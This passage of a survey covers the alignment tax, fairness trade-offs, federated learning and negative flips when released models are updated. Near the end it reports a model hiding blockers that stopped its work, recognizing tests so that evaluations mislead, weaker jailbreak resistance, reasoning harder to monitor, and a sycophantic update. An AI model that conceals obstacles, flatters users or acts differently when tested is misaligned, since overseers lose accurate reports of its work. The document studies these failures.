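OGPSA protects only the capabilities its reference examples cover. When Sun and colleagues used the helpfulness gradient alone in DPO on Qwen, the model's score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 3.33 to 1.94. With both gridients, it was 3.35. Neither set of examples covered resistance to misleading changes in a question's wording, and scores on AdvGLUE, which tests this, fell in five of the six runs.

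### Removing only the conflict

A safety update that happens to improve reasoning needs no correction. NSPO and OGPSA nevertheless remove the shared part of the gradient whether it would help or harm. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, check the sign first. If the inner product of the safety gradient g_s and the reasoning gradient g_r is negative, their method replaces g_s with

g_s − (g_s·g_r / |g_r|²) g_r,

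which is at right angles to g_r. Otherwise it leaves g_s alone. The model trains on reasoning problems at the same time, and the method favors problems whose gradients conflict least with safety.

The accompanying proof limits the total loss in reasoning to ½L times the sum of the squared step lengths, where L is the smoothness constant, so a small loss is still possible. The proof also treats reasoning as a single objective, so one reasoning benchmark can fall while another rises.

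In tests of models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on five capability benchmarks, five of the 15 scores fell. The largest drop was on LiveCodeBench, where the 7-billion-parameter model went from 39.8 to 33.7. In each of the other two models, scores fell on two benchmarks but the average rose.

Safety training made the model refuse harmless requests much more often, so a user with an innocent question about poisons would have been better off with the old model. On three sets of harmless requests, many of which resemble harmful ones, the 7-billion-weight model in that comparison refused 47.7% on average, up from 4.7% before safety training. Adding harmless examples to the training data lowered the rate to 22.3%, still almost five times the original.

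### Low-rank and localized updates

Restricting an update to a few directions is another way to limit the loss of capability. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) cites work by Mou and colleagues (2025) in which low-rank safety training kept capability within 1% of its original level. If a rank-8 update in 4,096 dimensions were unrelated to the directions that matter for other skills, its average overlap with each would be 8/4,096, or about 0.2%.

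Restricting updates to a low rank did not prevent capability loss in the OGPSA comparison. LoRA lowered more scores than ordinary training did, and in one run Llama's IFEval score dropped from 67.3 to 16.8. A low-rank update can still be large, and it is not constrained to avoid the directions that other skills depend on. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a more selective method, RPSA, which during safety training freezes the weights that are critical for reasoning.

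*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) restricts the training signal to 50 tokens (words or word fragments). The method first compares a model's activations on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions to find a direction associated with refusing. Adding this direction to the activations produces a "teacher" that refuses everything, and the method selects the 50 tokens whose probabilities the teacher most consistently raises. The original model then writes its own answers to 100 harmful requests, and training moves its probabilities for those tokens toward the teacher's.

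Across four models, none of the 28 safety scores got worse, but 12 of the 20 capability scores fell. AlpacaEval fell in all four models, by up to two points. Qwen2.5-7B's average capability score rose from 68.90 to 69.17, even though its AlpacaEval score fell by 1.98. No other score fell by more than two points, so all four updates are Pareto improvements if drops of up to two points are tolerated. These drops are unsurprising because the method limits the loss function to 50 tokens, while the weights it changes also affect the rest of the vocabulary.

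Li and colleagues also tested NSPO on the same models, and their results cast some doubt on its safety gains. The average success rate of harmful requests fell from 2.87% to 1.18% on Qwen3-4B but did not improve on the other three models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, on which Niu and colleagues had reported improvements on every safety benchmark. The two teams used different test settings, which may explain some of the difference.

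### Safety and capability as directions

Young's paper is an attempt to explain the alignment tax with geometry. It assumes that safety and capability each correspond to a direction in the space of a model's internal signals. Let v and c be these directions, both of length one, with an angle α between them. Training shifts the signals by δ, whose length can be at most B. The changes in safety and capability are then

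ΔS = v·δ and ΔC = c·δ.

For any chosen change in capability, the greatest possible safety gain is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

The possible results form an ellipse when ΔS is plotted against ΔC, and this equation gives its upper edge. At 90 degrees the ellipse is a circle, and the largest safety gain comes with no change in capability.

Setting ΔS equal to ΔC gives the largest gain that both can have at once, B cos(α/2). Young derives this formula for two safety goals with capability held fixed, but it follows from the same equation here. When α is 60 degrees, both objectives can gain 87% of what each could gain alone. This falls to 50% at 120 degrees and 9% at 170 degrees.

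The last figure is higher than the guarantee of less than 1% for two gradients 170 degrees apart because that guarantee allows for curvature, whereas Young assumes the model can move the full distance B in any direction.

### Why the tax rate can't show who gains

Young defines the *alignment tax rate* as the squared length of the part of v that lies within the capability directions. With one capability it is

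τ = cos² α.

Squaring removes the sign, so the rate is the same whether the objectives help each other or conflict. The table shows this for B = 1.

| Angle | Tax rate τ | Capability change from a step straight toward safety | Safety gain with capability held fixed | Largest equal gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.97 | +0.98 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 60° | 0.25 | +0.50 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 120° | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
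| 170° | 0.97 | −0.98 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

When the safety and capability directions are 10 degrees apart, safety training improves capability almost as much as safety, yet the tax rate is 97%. As with any two gradients, an update can improve both unless their directions are exactly opposed. With several capabilities, an update can improve safety and every capability if and only if all these directions lie in one half-space.

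Young's description of the equation gets the sign wrong in places. At an angle of zero, the equation reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. Yet Young calls the trade-off in this case "linear and unavoidable", and later writes that any safety gain there lowers capability by almost the same amount. That would be true at 180 degrees, where ΔS = −ΔC. The paper's discussion of "negative tax" correctly shows that a capability gain can add to safety when the directions align.

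More charitably, Young may have in mind dangerous capabilities, such as knowing how to make toxic chemicals. Removing the danger then means removing the knowledge, but the safety and capability directions would then be nearly opposite, and the angle between them should be near 180 degrees.

The tax rate correctly measures how much safety is lost by holding capability exactly fixed, which is what NSPO and OGPSA are designed to do. The remaining safety gain is B√(1 − τ). At 120 degrees this is worthwhile, since a developer gives up 13% of the safety gain and avoids a loss of capability. At 60 degrees the same rule gives up 13% of the safety gain and also a capability gain of 0.50. The rule in SAVeR² would correct the update at 120 degrees but leave it unchanged at 60.

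Young suggests that NSPO's losses in mathematics and coding reflect higher tax rates for those skills. Niu and colleagues' results don't fit this well. The largest loss was on everyday instructions, while school mathematics improved in both models and coding changed by at most 0.06 points. Under the theory, tax rates also can't explain such losses, because an update at right angles to a capability leaves it unchanged whatever its tax rate. The losses must come from something outside the linear model, such as the eigenvalue cutoff, skills that the sample missed, or curvature.

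### Whether a constraint can make joint gains easier

According to Young, preserving a capability can sometimes reduce a conflict between two safety goals. Suppose the directions for harmlessness and helpfulness have an inner product of −0.25, which puts them about 104 degrees apart, and their inner products with the direction for reasoning ability are 0.5 and −0.5 respectively. Part of their conflict then comes from reasoning. When reasoning is held fixed, the angle between what remains of the two directions is 90 degrees, and the cosine of half the angle rises from 0.61 to 0.71.

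However, Young measures these gains relative to the best result for each goal under the constraint, which is 87% of the best result without it. In absolute terms, the equal gain is 0.71 × 0.87 = 0.61, exactly what it was without the constraint. A constraint only removes possible updates, so it can't create a joint improvement that wasn't already available, though it might help training find one that was.

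### Overlap that shrinks with model size

Young also splits the tax rate into two parts, τ = τ₀ + R. The first part, τ₀, comes from overlap in the tasks themselves. For example, persuasive and manipulative writing may both require representing what the reader believes, and this would be just as true for a larger model. The second part, R, arises because a model has to fit many unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions, so some of their directions overlap by chance.

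If m unrelated capabilities have random directions in d dimensions, R is m/d on average. For 100 capabilities and 4,096 dimensions, R is 0.024, and holding all of the capabilities fixed would reduce the safety gain by about 1.2%. Doubling d halves R if m stays the same, but R doesn't shrink if m grows in proportion to d.

This could help explain why large models had a smaller alignment tax than small ones in the early studies, but Young measured no angles in real models. Young proposes tracking each capability's tax rate across models of increasing size. A rate that keeps falling would indicate accidental overlap, and one that levels off would indicate overlap in the tasks themselves. Because the rate is a square, a developer would also need the sign of the inner product to know whether the lasting overlap is a conflict or a source of joint gains.

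## Groups of people who want different things

Preference training treats "what people want" as one thing to improve, but people differ. Two speakers of different dialects may both want the right dose of a medicine, while the model interprets one dialect more accurately than the other. A model that never made mistakes would be best for both of them. Other people want different answers to the same prompt, such as a short one and a long one, so no single answer is best for everyone, however capable the model is.

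### Harm that equality requires and harm that it doesn't

When groups share a standard, a developer may want to narrow the gap between the best-served and the worst-served group. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2019), in *Fairness With Minimal Harm*, propose doing this without "unnecessary harm". Let R_a(h) be the average loss of model h on people in group a. The gap is the largest difference between two groups,

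Γ(h) = max |R_a(h) − R_b(h)|.

Their rule considers only models on the Pareto front and picks the one with the smallest gap. This prevents lowering one group's results when another available model would serve every group at least as well and some group better.

The rule still allows harm when it is necessary to narrow the gap, so switching to the chosen model may not be a Pareto improvement. Martinez and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from clinical notes whether intensive care patients would die. They divided patients into eight groups by outcome, age and ethnicity. The table gives the range of accuracy across groups, in percent.

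| | Ordinary training | Pareto-fair | Pareto-fair, then equalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four groups who survived | 97.5–99.1 | 71.4–83.4 | 71.3–72.1 |
| Four groups who died | 21.4–32.6 | 72.5–83.3 | 71.2–74.1 |
| All patients | 89.5 | 75.7 | 71.9 |

Pareto-fair training helped the four groups of patients who died and harmed the four groups who survived, which made up almost 89% of patients. Some conflict was likely, because a model that predicts death more readily is right more often about patients who die and wrong more often about those who survive.

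The last column adds a standard correction for age and ethnicity, which can replace some predictions with random ones. The correction narrowed the average gap from 17.1 to 13.1 points. But accuracy fell in all eight groups, though by only 0.1 points in two of them.

### Equality by making everyone worse off

Philosophers and lawyers use the term *levelling down* for reaching equality by making the better-off worse off. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found a more extreme version in image models. They tested a range of established fairness methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, with men and women as the two groups, and every one of these methods lowered accuracy for the worse-served group as well as the better-served one.

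Their explanation is that modern image models are large enough to fit their training images almost perfectly. The model then has nearly zero error on both groups' training images, so a fairness penalty computed on those images has little effect. The gap appears on new images, where the model generalizes better for one group. A common fairness measure is the difference between the groups' true positive rates (the share of people with some attribute whom the model correctly labels as having it). A model that guesses at random scores perfectly on this measure, so a method can appear to improve fairness just by adding errors.

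*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) traces levelling down to maximizing accuracy while enforcing equality. If a developer can't raise the worse-served group's score, the only way to make the scores equal is to lower the other group's. Dropping the equality requirement can help both groups. *What is Fair?* (Balashankar, Lees and colleagues, 2019) gives an artificial example in which the most accurate model with equal results is right 60% of the time for each group. Moving its decision threshold raises accuracy to 71% for one group and 63% for the other.

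Zietlow and colleagues also helped both groups on CelebA by using an image generator to blend photos that shared a label, which gave the model more varied training data. With 10,000 original photos, average accuracy over 32 labels rose from 89.41% to 89.58%, and accuracy for the worse-served group rose from 85.68% to 85.91%. The gap in true positive rates grew from 23.2 to 24.7 points, so a developer who judged the update by that measure would have rejected it.

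These gains are small, and they did not hold when the groups were divided more finely. When Zietlow and colleagues split each sex by whether the person had the attribute in question, a version that targeted the worst-served group raised that group's accuracy from 61.74% to 68.06% on the full set of 160,000 photos. Overall accuracy fell from 87.37% to 85.77%, so accuracy must have fallen for at least one other group.

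### When a shared model is worse than one's own

*Federated learning* provides direct counts of who gains and who loses. Participants such as phone users, hospitals or banks each train a copy of a model on their own data and send only the weight changes to a server, which combines them into one shared model. Each participant can compare the shared model with one trained only on its own data. If a participant already uses such a local model, that model is both the specialist baseline and the previous-model baseline.

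Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (*Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation*, 2020) made this comparison for 80,000 Reddit users, using a next-word prediction model with 10 million weights. They also made it for 100 simulated participants, splitting a set of images among them and using a model with 11.2 million weights. The table shows how many participants had a model of their own that was more accurate than the shared one.

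| How the server combines changes | Reddit users (of 80,000) | Image participants (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 7,377 (9.2%) | 1 |
| Average with privacy protection | 16,931 (21.2%) | 11 |
| Median | 41,720 (52.2%) | 34 |

The privacy protection limits the size of each participant's contribution and adds noise. The median protects the model against malicious participants by reducing the influence of outliers. Both also reduce the influence of honest participants with unusual data. The individual Reddit results are noisy because each user's test set was a tenth of their 150 to 500 posts, but noise alone would not explain why the count rises so much from one method to the next.

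Results for lenders look better. In *FedIncome*, Amed, Sen and Banerjee (2026) divided more than a million loans by US state to simulate 50 lenders that estimate borrowers' incomes. When they grouped the lenders by number of loans, every group did better on average with the shared model than with models trained only on each lender's own data, although individual lenders may still have done worse. Lenders with few loans gained most on average, as one would expect if the main benefit is access to more data.

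In *Maximizing Global Model Appeal in Federated Learning* (Cho, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues, 2022), participants could leave if the shared model had a higher loss than a model they had briefly trained alone. Ordinary averaging satisfied only 4% of 100 participants on one image dataset and 2% of 500 on another. A method designed to satisfy as many as possible reached 37% and 25%. It concentrates on participants close to being satisfied and gives almost no weight to those far from it, which is nearly the opposite of a unanimity rule.

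*Graph-Based Dynamic Expert Selection for Personalized Federated Learning* (Mueller and Street, 2026) counts the participants who lost more than half a point in each of eight settings. It compares a simple shared predictor, which averages the outputs of all participants' models, with the paper's own method, FedDES, which learns which models to use for each participant and input. These are six of the settings.

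| Data | Participants | Worse off with the average | Worse off with FedDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday images, very different mixes of categories | 20 | 98.3% | 3.3% |
| Everyday images, less different mixes | 20 | 86.7% | 0% |
| Images in different styles | 12 | 13.9% | 0% |
| Brain scans | 8 | 29.2% | 8.3% |
| Intensive care records | 50 | 53.3% | 15.3% |
| Simulated bank fraud | 5 | 66.7% | 13.3% |

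An average gain gives little information about how many participants do worse. FML, an older method that trains personal models alongside a common one, raised average performance in seven of the eight settings, but in each of those seven it left between 8% and 32% of participants worse off. On the images in different styles, it gained 4 points on average while 19% of participants did worse.

FedDES did much better partly because it doesn't give everyone the same predictor. Even so, in the setting with different image styles, where no participant lost more than half a point, 6.4% of test images were negative flips, meaning that FedDES got them wrong and the participant's own model got them right.

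The large differences between these studies fit an observation in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019). A shared model has a clear advantage when participants have little data and their data are alike, but local models do much better when participants attach different labels to the same input, a disagreement that more data can't resolve.

### When groups rank the same answers differently

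Suppose many people ask a chatbot, "How can I sleep better?" Some want a brief answer and others want detail, but the chatbot can't tell who wants which. It has four possible answers and gives each with some probability. The invented scores measure how much each group values each answer.

| Answer | Value to people who want brevity | Value to people who want detail | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
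| A: a one-line tip | 10 | 2 | 30% |
| B: a short paragraph | 7 | 7 | 20% |
| C: a full guide | 2 | 10 | 30% |
| D: a full guide with an error in it | 1 | 5 | 20% |

The average value is 5.2 for people who want brevity and 6.0 for people who want detail. Both groups rank D below C, so D is a *dominated* answer. Moving D's 20% to C raises the averages to 5.4 and 7.0, which is a strict Pareto improvement. The move helps both groups whatever the exact scores, as long as they prefer C to D.

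The remaining answers, A, B and C, are undominated, and the two groups rank them in opposite order. Moving probability from one of them to another always helps one group and harms the other. Even by changing several probabilities at once, a developer who knows only the rankings can't be sure of harming neither group. To be sure of not harming people who want brevity, a change must not lower the chance of A or the combined chance of A and B. For people who want detail, it must not lower the chance of C or the combined chance of B and C. If the combined chance of A and B can't fall, the chance of C can't rise, and since it can't fall either, it must stay the same. The same argument applies to A, so the chance of B can't change either. This test is called *stochastic dominance*, and the training method stochastically dominant preference optimization is named after it.

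If the scores are meaningful, a compromise can still help both groups. Moving 30 percentage points from A and 30 from C to B raises the groups' average scores from 5.4 and 7.0 to 6.0 and 7.6. Both groups gain because each gives B a score of 7, while an even chance of A or C averages only 6. People who want brevity lose their chance of getting their favorite answer, so whether this is an improvement for them depends on how much they prefer that answer to B.

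After this change the chatbot gives B 80% of the time and C 20%, and any further change that raises one group's average must lower the other's. Multiplying the first group's value by 3 and the second group's by 5 and adding the results gives 56 for both B and C, 40 for A and 28 for D. The chatbot therefore already averages 56, the most any mixture of the four can reach. Raising one group's average without lowering the other's would push that total above 56.

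Adding groups makes dominated answers rarer. If groups ranked answers independently and at random, two groups would agree on half of all pairs, and ten would all agree on only one pair in 512. Real groups agree more often because almost everyone dislikes errors, but a model that has already learned to avoid errors has fewer dominated answers left to drop.

### When the model can tell who is asking

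The conflict disappears if the chatbot is told which group each person belongs to, since it can give A to one group and C to the other, for an average of 10 each. If it instead has to infer the group and identifies it correctly 80% of the time, each group still averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, which is better for both than any shared mix the developer tried above. Developers can also serve each group a different model, but a single model that receives the right information can do the same job.

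The language of a prompt is one such clue. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that changing the prompt language works better for matching a country's opinions when only that country uses the language. A prompt in Spanish may instead produce the average opinion of all Spanish-speaking countries.

A person's past choices are more specific. Zhao and colleagues used them in PAFO, their method for training reward models that also serve users with uncommon preferences. All of their users were simulated. In the Personal-LLM dataset, 100 users each weighted the scores of ten existing reward models differently, and the minority was the 15% whose choices other users shared least. In the DSP dataset, each of 500 users preferred one of five styles of answer, and the minority was the users who preferred any of the three least common styles, each preferred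 by only 5% of users.

PAFO first trains a reward model on everyone's choices, then trains a copy of it further on each minority group's data. For each pair of answers, the target is how far the copy for the user's group scores the preferred answer above the rejected one. PAFO then trains a single final model to match these targets and fit the users' actual choices. The method needs group labels only during training. In use, the final model receives a user ID and examples of answers the user liked before.

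The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the model, built on Qwen3-4B, picked the answer the user preferred. Every row uses the same kind of personal information.

| Training | Personal-LLM minority | Personal-LLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.33 | 89.29 | 69.67 | 78.40 |
| Further training on minority data alone | 86.67 | 74.47 | 82.73 | 49.41 |
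| More weight on minority examples | 73.33 | 90.12 | 72.73 | 76.38 |
| PAFO | 75.00 | 91.06 | 74.47 | 78.72 |

On both datasets, PAFO is a strict Pareto improvement over ordinary training on the same information. The much simpler method of giving minority examples more weight also helped both groups on Personal-LLM, but it left the DSP majority two points worse off. Some of the gains were measured on few examples. The Personal-LLM minority had 15 users with 20 test pairs each, so its gain of 4.67 points comes from 14 more correct choices out of 300.

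Joint gains are possible here despite opposite preferences because the reward model uses personal information, so it can give the same answer a high score for one user and a low score for another. These results measure how well it predicts preferences. A chatbot trained with it would face the conflict in the sleep example again when writing answers, unless it also had information about the user. Zhao and colleagues did not have people check the results.

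### Preference tuning on different people's feedback

Researchers could test whether preference tuning helps every group by asking people from each group to rate a model's answers before and after tuning. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) measures something close to this, reporting 65–69% accuracy at identifying preferred answers in each of seven languages, including German, Russian and Japanese. The similar accuracy across languages is encouraging, but without a before-and-after comparison we can't rule out that some speakers gained while others lost.

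*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected feedback from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Participants used five scales, including toxicity and emotional awareness, to rate a chatbot's responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

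The researchers then fine-tuned seven models, each with 1 to 14 billion weights, separately on each group's ratings. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, scored the results. These are the average differences between models trained on two groups' feedback.

| Feedback compared | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
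| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

The developer's choice of whose feedback to use therefore changes the model slightly. In another of their experiments, tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no tuning, about seven times the difference between the model trained on women's feedback and the one trained on men's.

These scores can't show which groups gained, because GPT-4o-mini applied one standard to every model and the groups disagreed about that standard. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but a response it scored as more emotionally aware may not have seemed so to the conservative or Black participants. People within each group also disagreed. Agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. Even a model that matched a group's average rating would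 therefore displease many of its members.

Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement between raters.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rating chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

They conclude that disagreement contains useful information. The result for averaging supports this, because averaging kept nearly all of the benefit even though, like majority voting, it reduces the ratings of each response to one. Requiring full agreement may have done poorly simply because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of responses, which left only about 15% to train on.

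## New versions of released models: answers lost, and how to tell loss from noise

When a developer replaces one released model with another, anyone can compare the two question by question and count the negative flips.

### Two negative flip rates

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced the *negative flip rate* for image classifiers. They count the items that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, then divide by the number of all test items. Other researchers divide by the number of items that the old model got right, which gives a higher figure. If the old model answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one gets 100 of those wrong, the rate is 10% by the first method and 25% by the second.

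The share of all items whose answers are lost helps explain a change in accuracy, which equals the share gained minus the share lost. The share of previously correct answers that are lost matters more to users, because it estimates how often an answer they relied on will become wrong.

Two equally accurate models can still disagree on many answers. Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection that differed only in their random starting weights. Each was right on 78.3% of test images, but they differed on 10.4%. If gains and losses are equally common, switching from one network to the other causes negative flips on 5.2% of images. These flips come from the randomness of training, so a negative flip is weak evidence that the new model had to give up one answer to gain another.

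Yan and colleagues also tried to prevent flips by penalizing the new model for departing from the old one's outputs, with extra weight on training images that the old model got right. When they retrained a network of the same design, this cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% of images, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the outputs of many networks, in both the old and the new system, reduced negative flips to 1.70%, but required 187 million weights instead of 12 million.

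In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) studied the problem in language models. A company that has fine-tuned an open model with LoRA must repeat the fine-tuning when a new version of that model comes out. The researchers found negative flips even when the fine-tuning procedure stayed the same. To reduce these flips, they trained the new LoRA weights a little further. When the model being trained predicts the right token, it learns to match the ordinary updated model; otherwise, it learns to match the old model. This cut negative flips by up to 40%, for instance in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, so most remained.

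They also argue that users can be worse off when one wrong answer replaces another, because people learn to work around a model's familiar mistakes. Counting those changes as harm would make Pareto improvements even rarer.

### Five open-weight updates on six benchmarks

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) has the most detailed recent figures. It compares successive releases of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each model gave one answer per question and always chose the most probable next token, so rerunning it would give the same answer. The table shows the percentage of the old model's correct answers that the new model got wrong, with the change in accuracy in parentheses. HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests.

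| Update | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 29.3 (+2.1) | 41.5 (+4.5) | 2.6 (+3.1) | 5.2 (+7.5) | 12.0 (+1.2) | 13.5 (+2.8) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 29.1 (−0.6) | 29.4 (+1.1) | 8.1 (+4.8) | 20.0 (+23.6) | 19.8 (+6.1) | 10.1 (+2.2) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | 28.3 (+1.8) | 30.2 (+1.3) | 23.6 (+12.7) | 55.2 (+1.8) | 23.3 (+13.0) | 14.0 (+9.4) |
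| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 27.4 (+8.2) | 44.9 (+2.5) | 4.2 (+9.2) | 6.1 (+19.6) | 10.4 (+6.1) | 11.7 (+8.5) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 24.7 (+14.2) | 47.2 (+7.6) | 4.9 (+35.6) | 17.7 (+32.0) | 25.4 (+18.3) | 12.9 (+15.0) |

Four of the five updates are strict Pareto improvements if each benchmark counts as one objective. The exception is the Llama update, which lost 0.6 points on MMLU-Pro. No update qualifies on any benchmark if each question counts as an objective, because all 30 comparisons contain negative flips (questions that only the old version answered correctly), from 10 for Mistral on HumanEval to 365 for Qwen3 on MMLU-Pro.

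Even very large improvements came with losses. Gemma 2 gained 35.6 points on GSM8K but still got 32 questions wrong that its predecessor had answered correctly. Llama's accuracy on MMLU-Pro barely changed, but the new version got 277 questions wrong that the old one had answered correctly, and got about 259 right that the old one had missed.

Guessing explains some of the losses on multiple-choice tests. Accuracy on GPQA was close to the 25% expected from guessing. If both models guessed independently, the new one would lose three-quarters of the old one's correct answers. The actual losses were lower, at 29% to 47%, but many of these flips are probably lucky guesses that didn't repeat. A lucky guess is much less likely on GSM8K, where the model has to work out a number. In both Qwen updates, the old model solved more than 80% of the GSM8K problems, and the new one lost only 2.6% and 4.2%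 of those correct answers. Stronger models may therefore have lower flip rates on questions of this difficulty, though Sheng and Lu tested none of the largest models.

### No single warning sign

A developer who could predict which answers the new model will lose could keep the old model for those questions. Sheng and Lu tested several possible predictors and scored each by its *AUROC*, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen flipped question as riskier than a randomly chosen question that didn't flip. A useless predictor scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

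On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence did well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85. It was less reliable on programming, because a model can assign high confidence to a program that fails, and comparing the two models' probabilities helped more often. One such measure, *likelihood drift*, is how much more probable the new model's answer is under the new model than under the old one. Adding it to confidence raised the AUROC by 0.215 for the Gemma update on HumanEval but lowered it by 0.112 for the Mistral update. No measure was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely beat the best one. The HumanEval results are uncertain because each update had only 10 to 17 flips.

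The high scores on MMLU-Pro apply only to questions that the old model got right, and a company serving real users doesn't know which those are. Across all questions, the AUROC of confidence fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence tends to mark hard questions, and the old model often failed those too.

Sheng and Lu nevertheless tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model in three cases. The table compares the new model's confidence with one of the measures based on both models.

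| Update and benchmark | Lost answers recovered, using both models | Net change in accuracy | Lost answers recovered, using confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 12 of 45 | −0.3 | 18 of 45 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 8 of 26 | 0.0 | 4 of 26 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 5 of 17 | +1.8 | 0 of 17 |

Sending a question back to the old model can't cause a negative flip, since the user gets the old answer. But it can discard a correct new answer, and for Llama it did this as often as it recovered a correct old one. The gain for Gemma was three programming problems, and even that is somewhat optimistic because Sheng and Lu chose which measure to use after seeing the results. The best of these attempts recovered 40% of the lost answers.

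### Mixed results in released products

Companies seldom publish question-by-question comparisons of their own models, but their safety reports describe losses on whole objectives. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file (section "Blocker Deception"). The new model is an improvement for a manager worried about unauthorized actions, but it may be worse for one who relies on the model's own reports to find unfinished work.

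The loss also depends on the model's instructions. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions, so Codex users may lose little from the update. Developers who use the same weights without those instructions could lose more.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other changes from the system card. OpenAI found that both new models were less resistant to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that this makes test results more misleading over time, so equal scores may hide a decline. If so, a larger test of the same kind wouldn't help, because the extra questions would share the same bias.

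The previous release was also mixed. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to *prompt injections*, instructions an attacker hides in material the model reads. Astra was also less likely to take destructive actions, such as making unauthorized transactions. But the same update made the model's reasoning harder to monitor.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that its standard evaluations had looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so a rule that rejected any update with a measured loss would have accepted this one.

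### How much of a measured loss is chance

Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. If it is right with probability p, the chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one, which looks like a negative flip, is p(1 − p). Testing a model against itself on 100 questions, each of which it gets right 80% of the time, would show about 16 negative flips.

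Repeated sampling reduces this problem. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each model 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times and compared the share of correct answers before and after an update. To decide which differences to count, Cacioli borrowed the *reliable change index* from clinical psychology, where therapists use it to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than the questionnaire's measurement error. For each question, the index is

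RCI = (p_new − p_old) / S_diff,

where p_old and p_new are the two shares of correct answers and S_diff is the typical size of a difference caused by measurement error alone. To estimate S_diff, Cacioli split each model's ten answers into two halves many times and checked how well the halves agreed. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable loss.

Qwen3 was 2.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5, doing reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254 (12.7%). Llama 3.1 was 1.6 points more accurate than Llama 3. The figures conflict on how many questions it did reliably worse on, with about 206 in one set and 270 in another, or between 10% and 14% of the total. These rates are close to Sheng and Lu's for the same two updates on MMLU-Pro, where the new models lost 12.2% and 9.2% of all questions.

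But the index counts too many changes as reliable. It uses a single S_diff for every question, and more than half of the questions had no measurable noise because both versions always got them right or always got them wrong. Those questions lower the average error so much that a difference of two answers in ten passes the threshold. If the true chance of success is 50% in both versions, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least two about half the time. Cacioli describes the index as a simple approximation and reports that estimating error separately by difficulty classified even more changes as reliable. Any estimate that lets a two-answer difference pass is still wrong for a question with a 50% chance of success in both versions.

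Cacioli's check against chance can't show whether the losses are real. It shuffles the version labels at random, which doesn't change the number of changes, so it tests whether gains outnumber losses. For Qwen, 95% of shuffles gave no more than 299 reliable losses, so the actual 254 were within the range of chance. Tossing a coin to decide the direction of each of the 560 changes would give almost exactly the same limit.

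The size of the changes is better evidence. On at least half of Qwen's 560 reliably changed questions, the number of correct answers out of ten changed by nine or ten. If nothing had changed, a difference that large would occur on at most about four in 100,000 questions. For Llama, half the changes were of at least five answers out of ten. Chance would produce changes that large on at most 4% of the 952 questions Cacioli could analyze, or about 40, but they occurred on more than 200. Many of the changes in both updates are therefore real, although the exact number of losses is uncertain.

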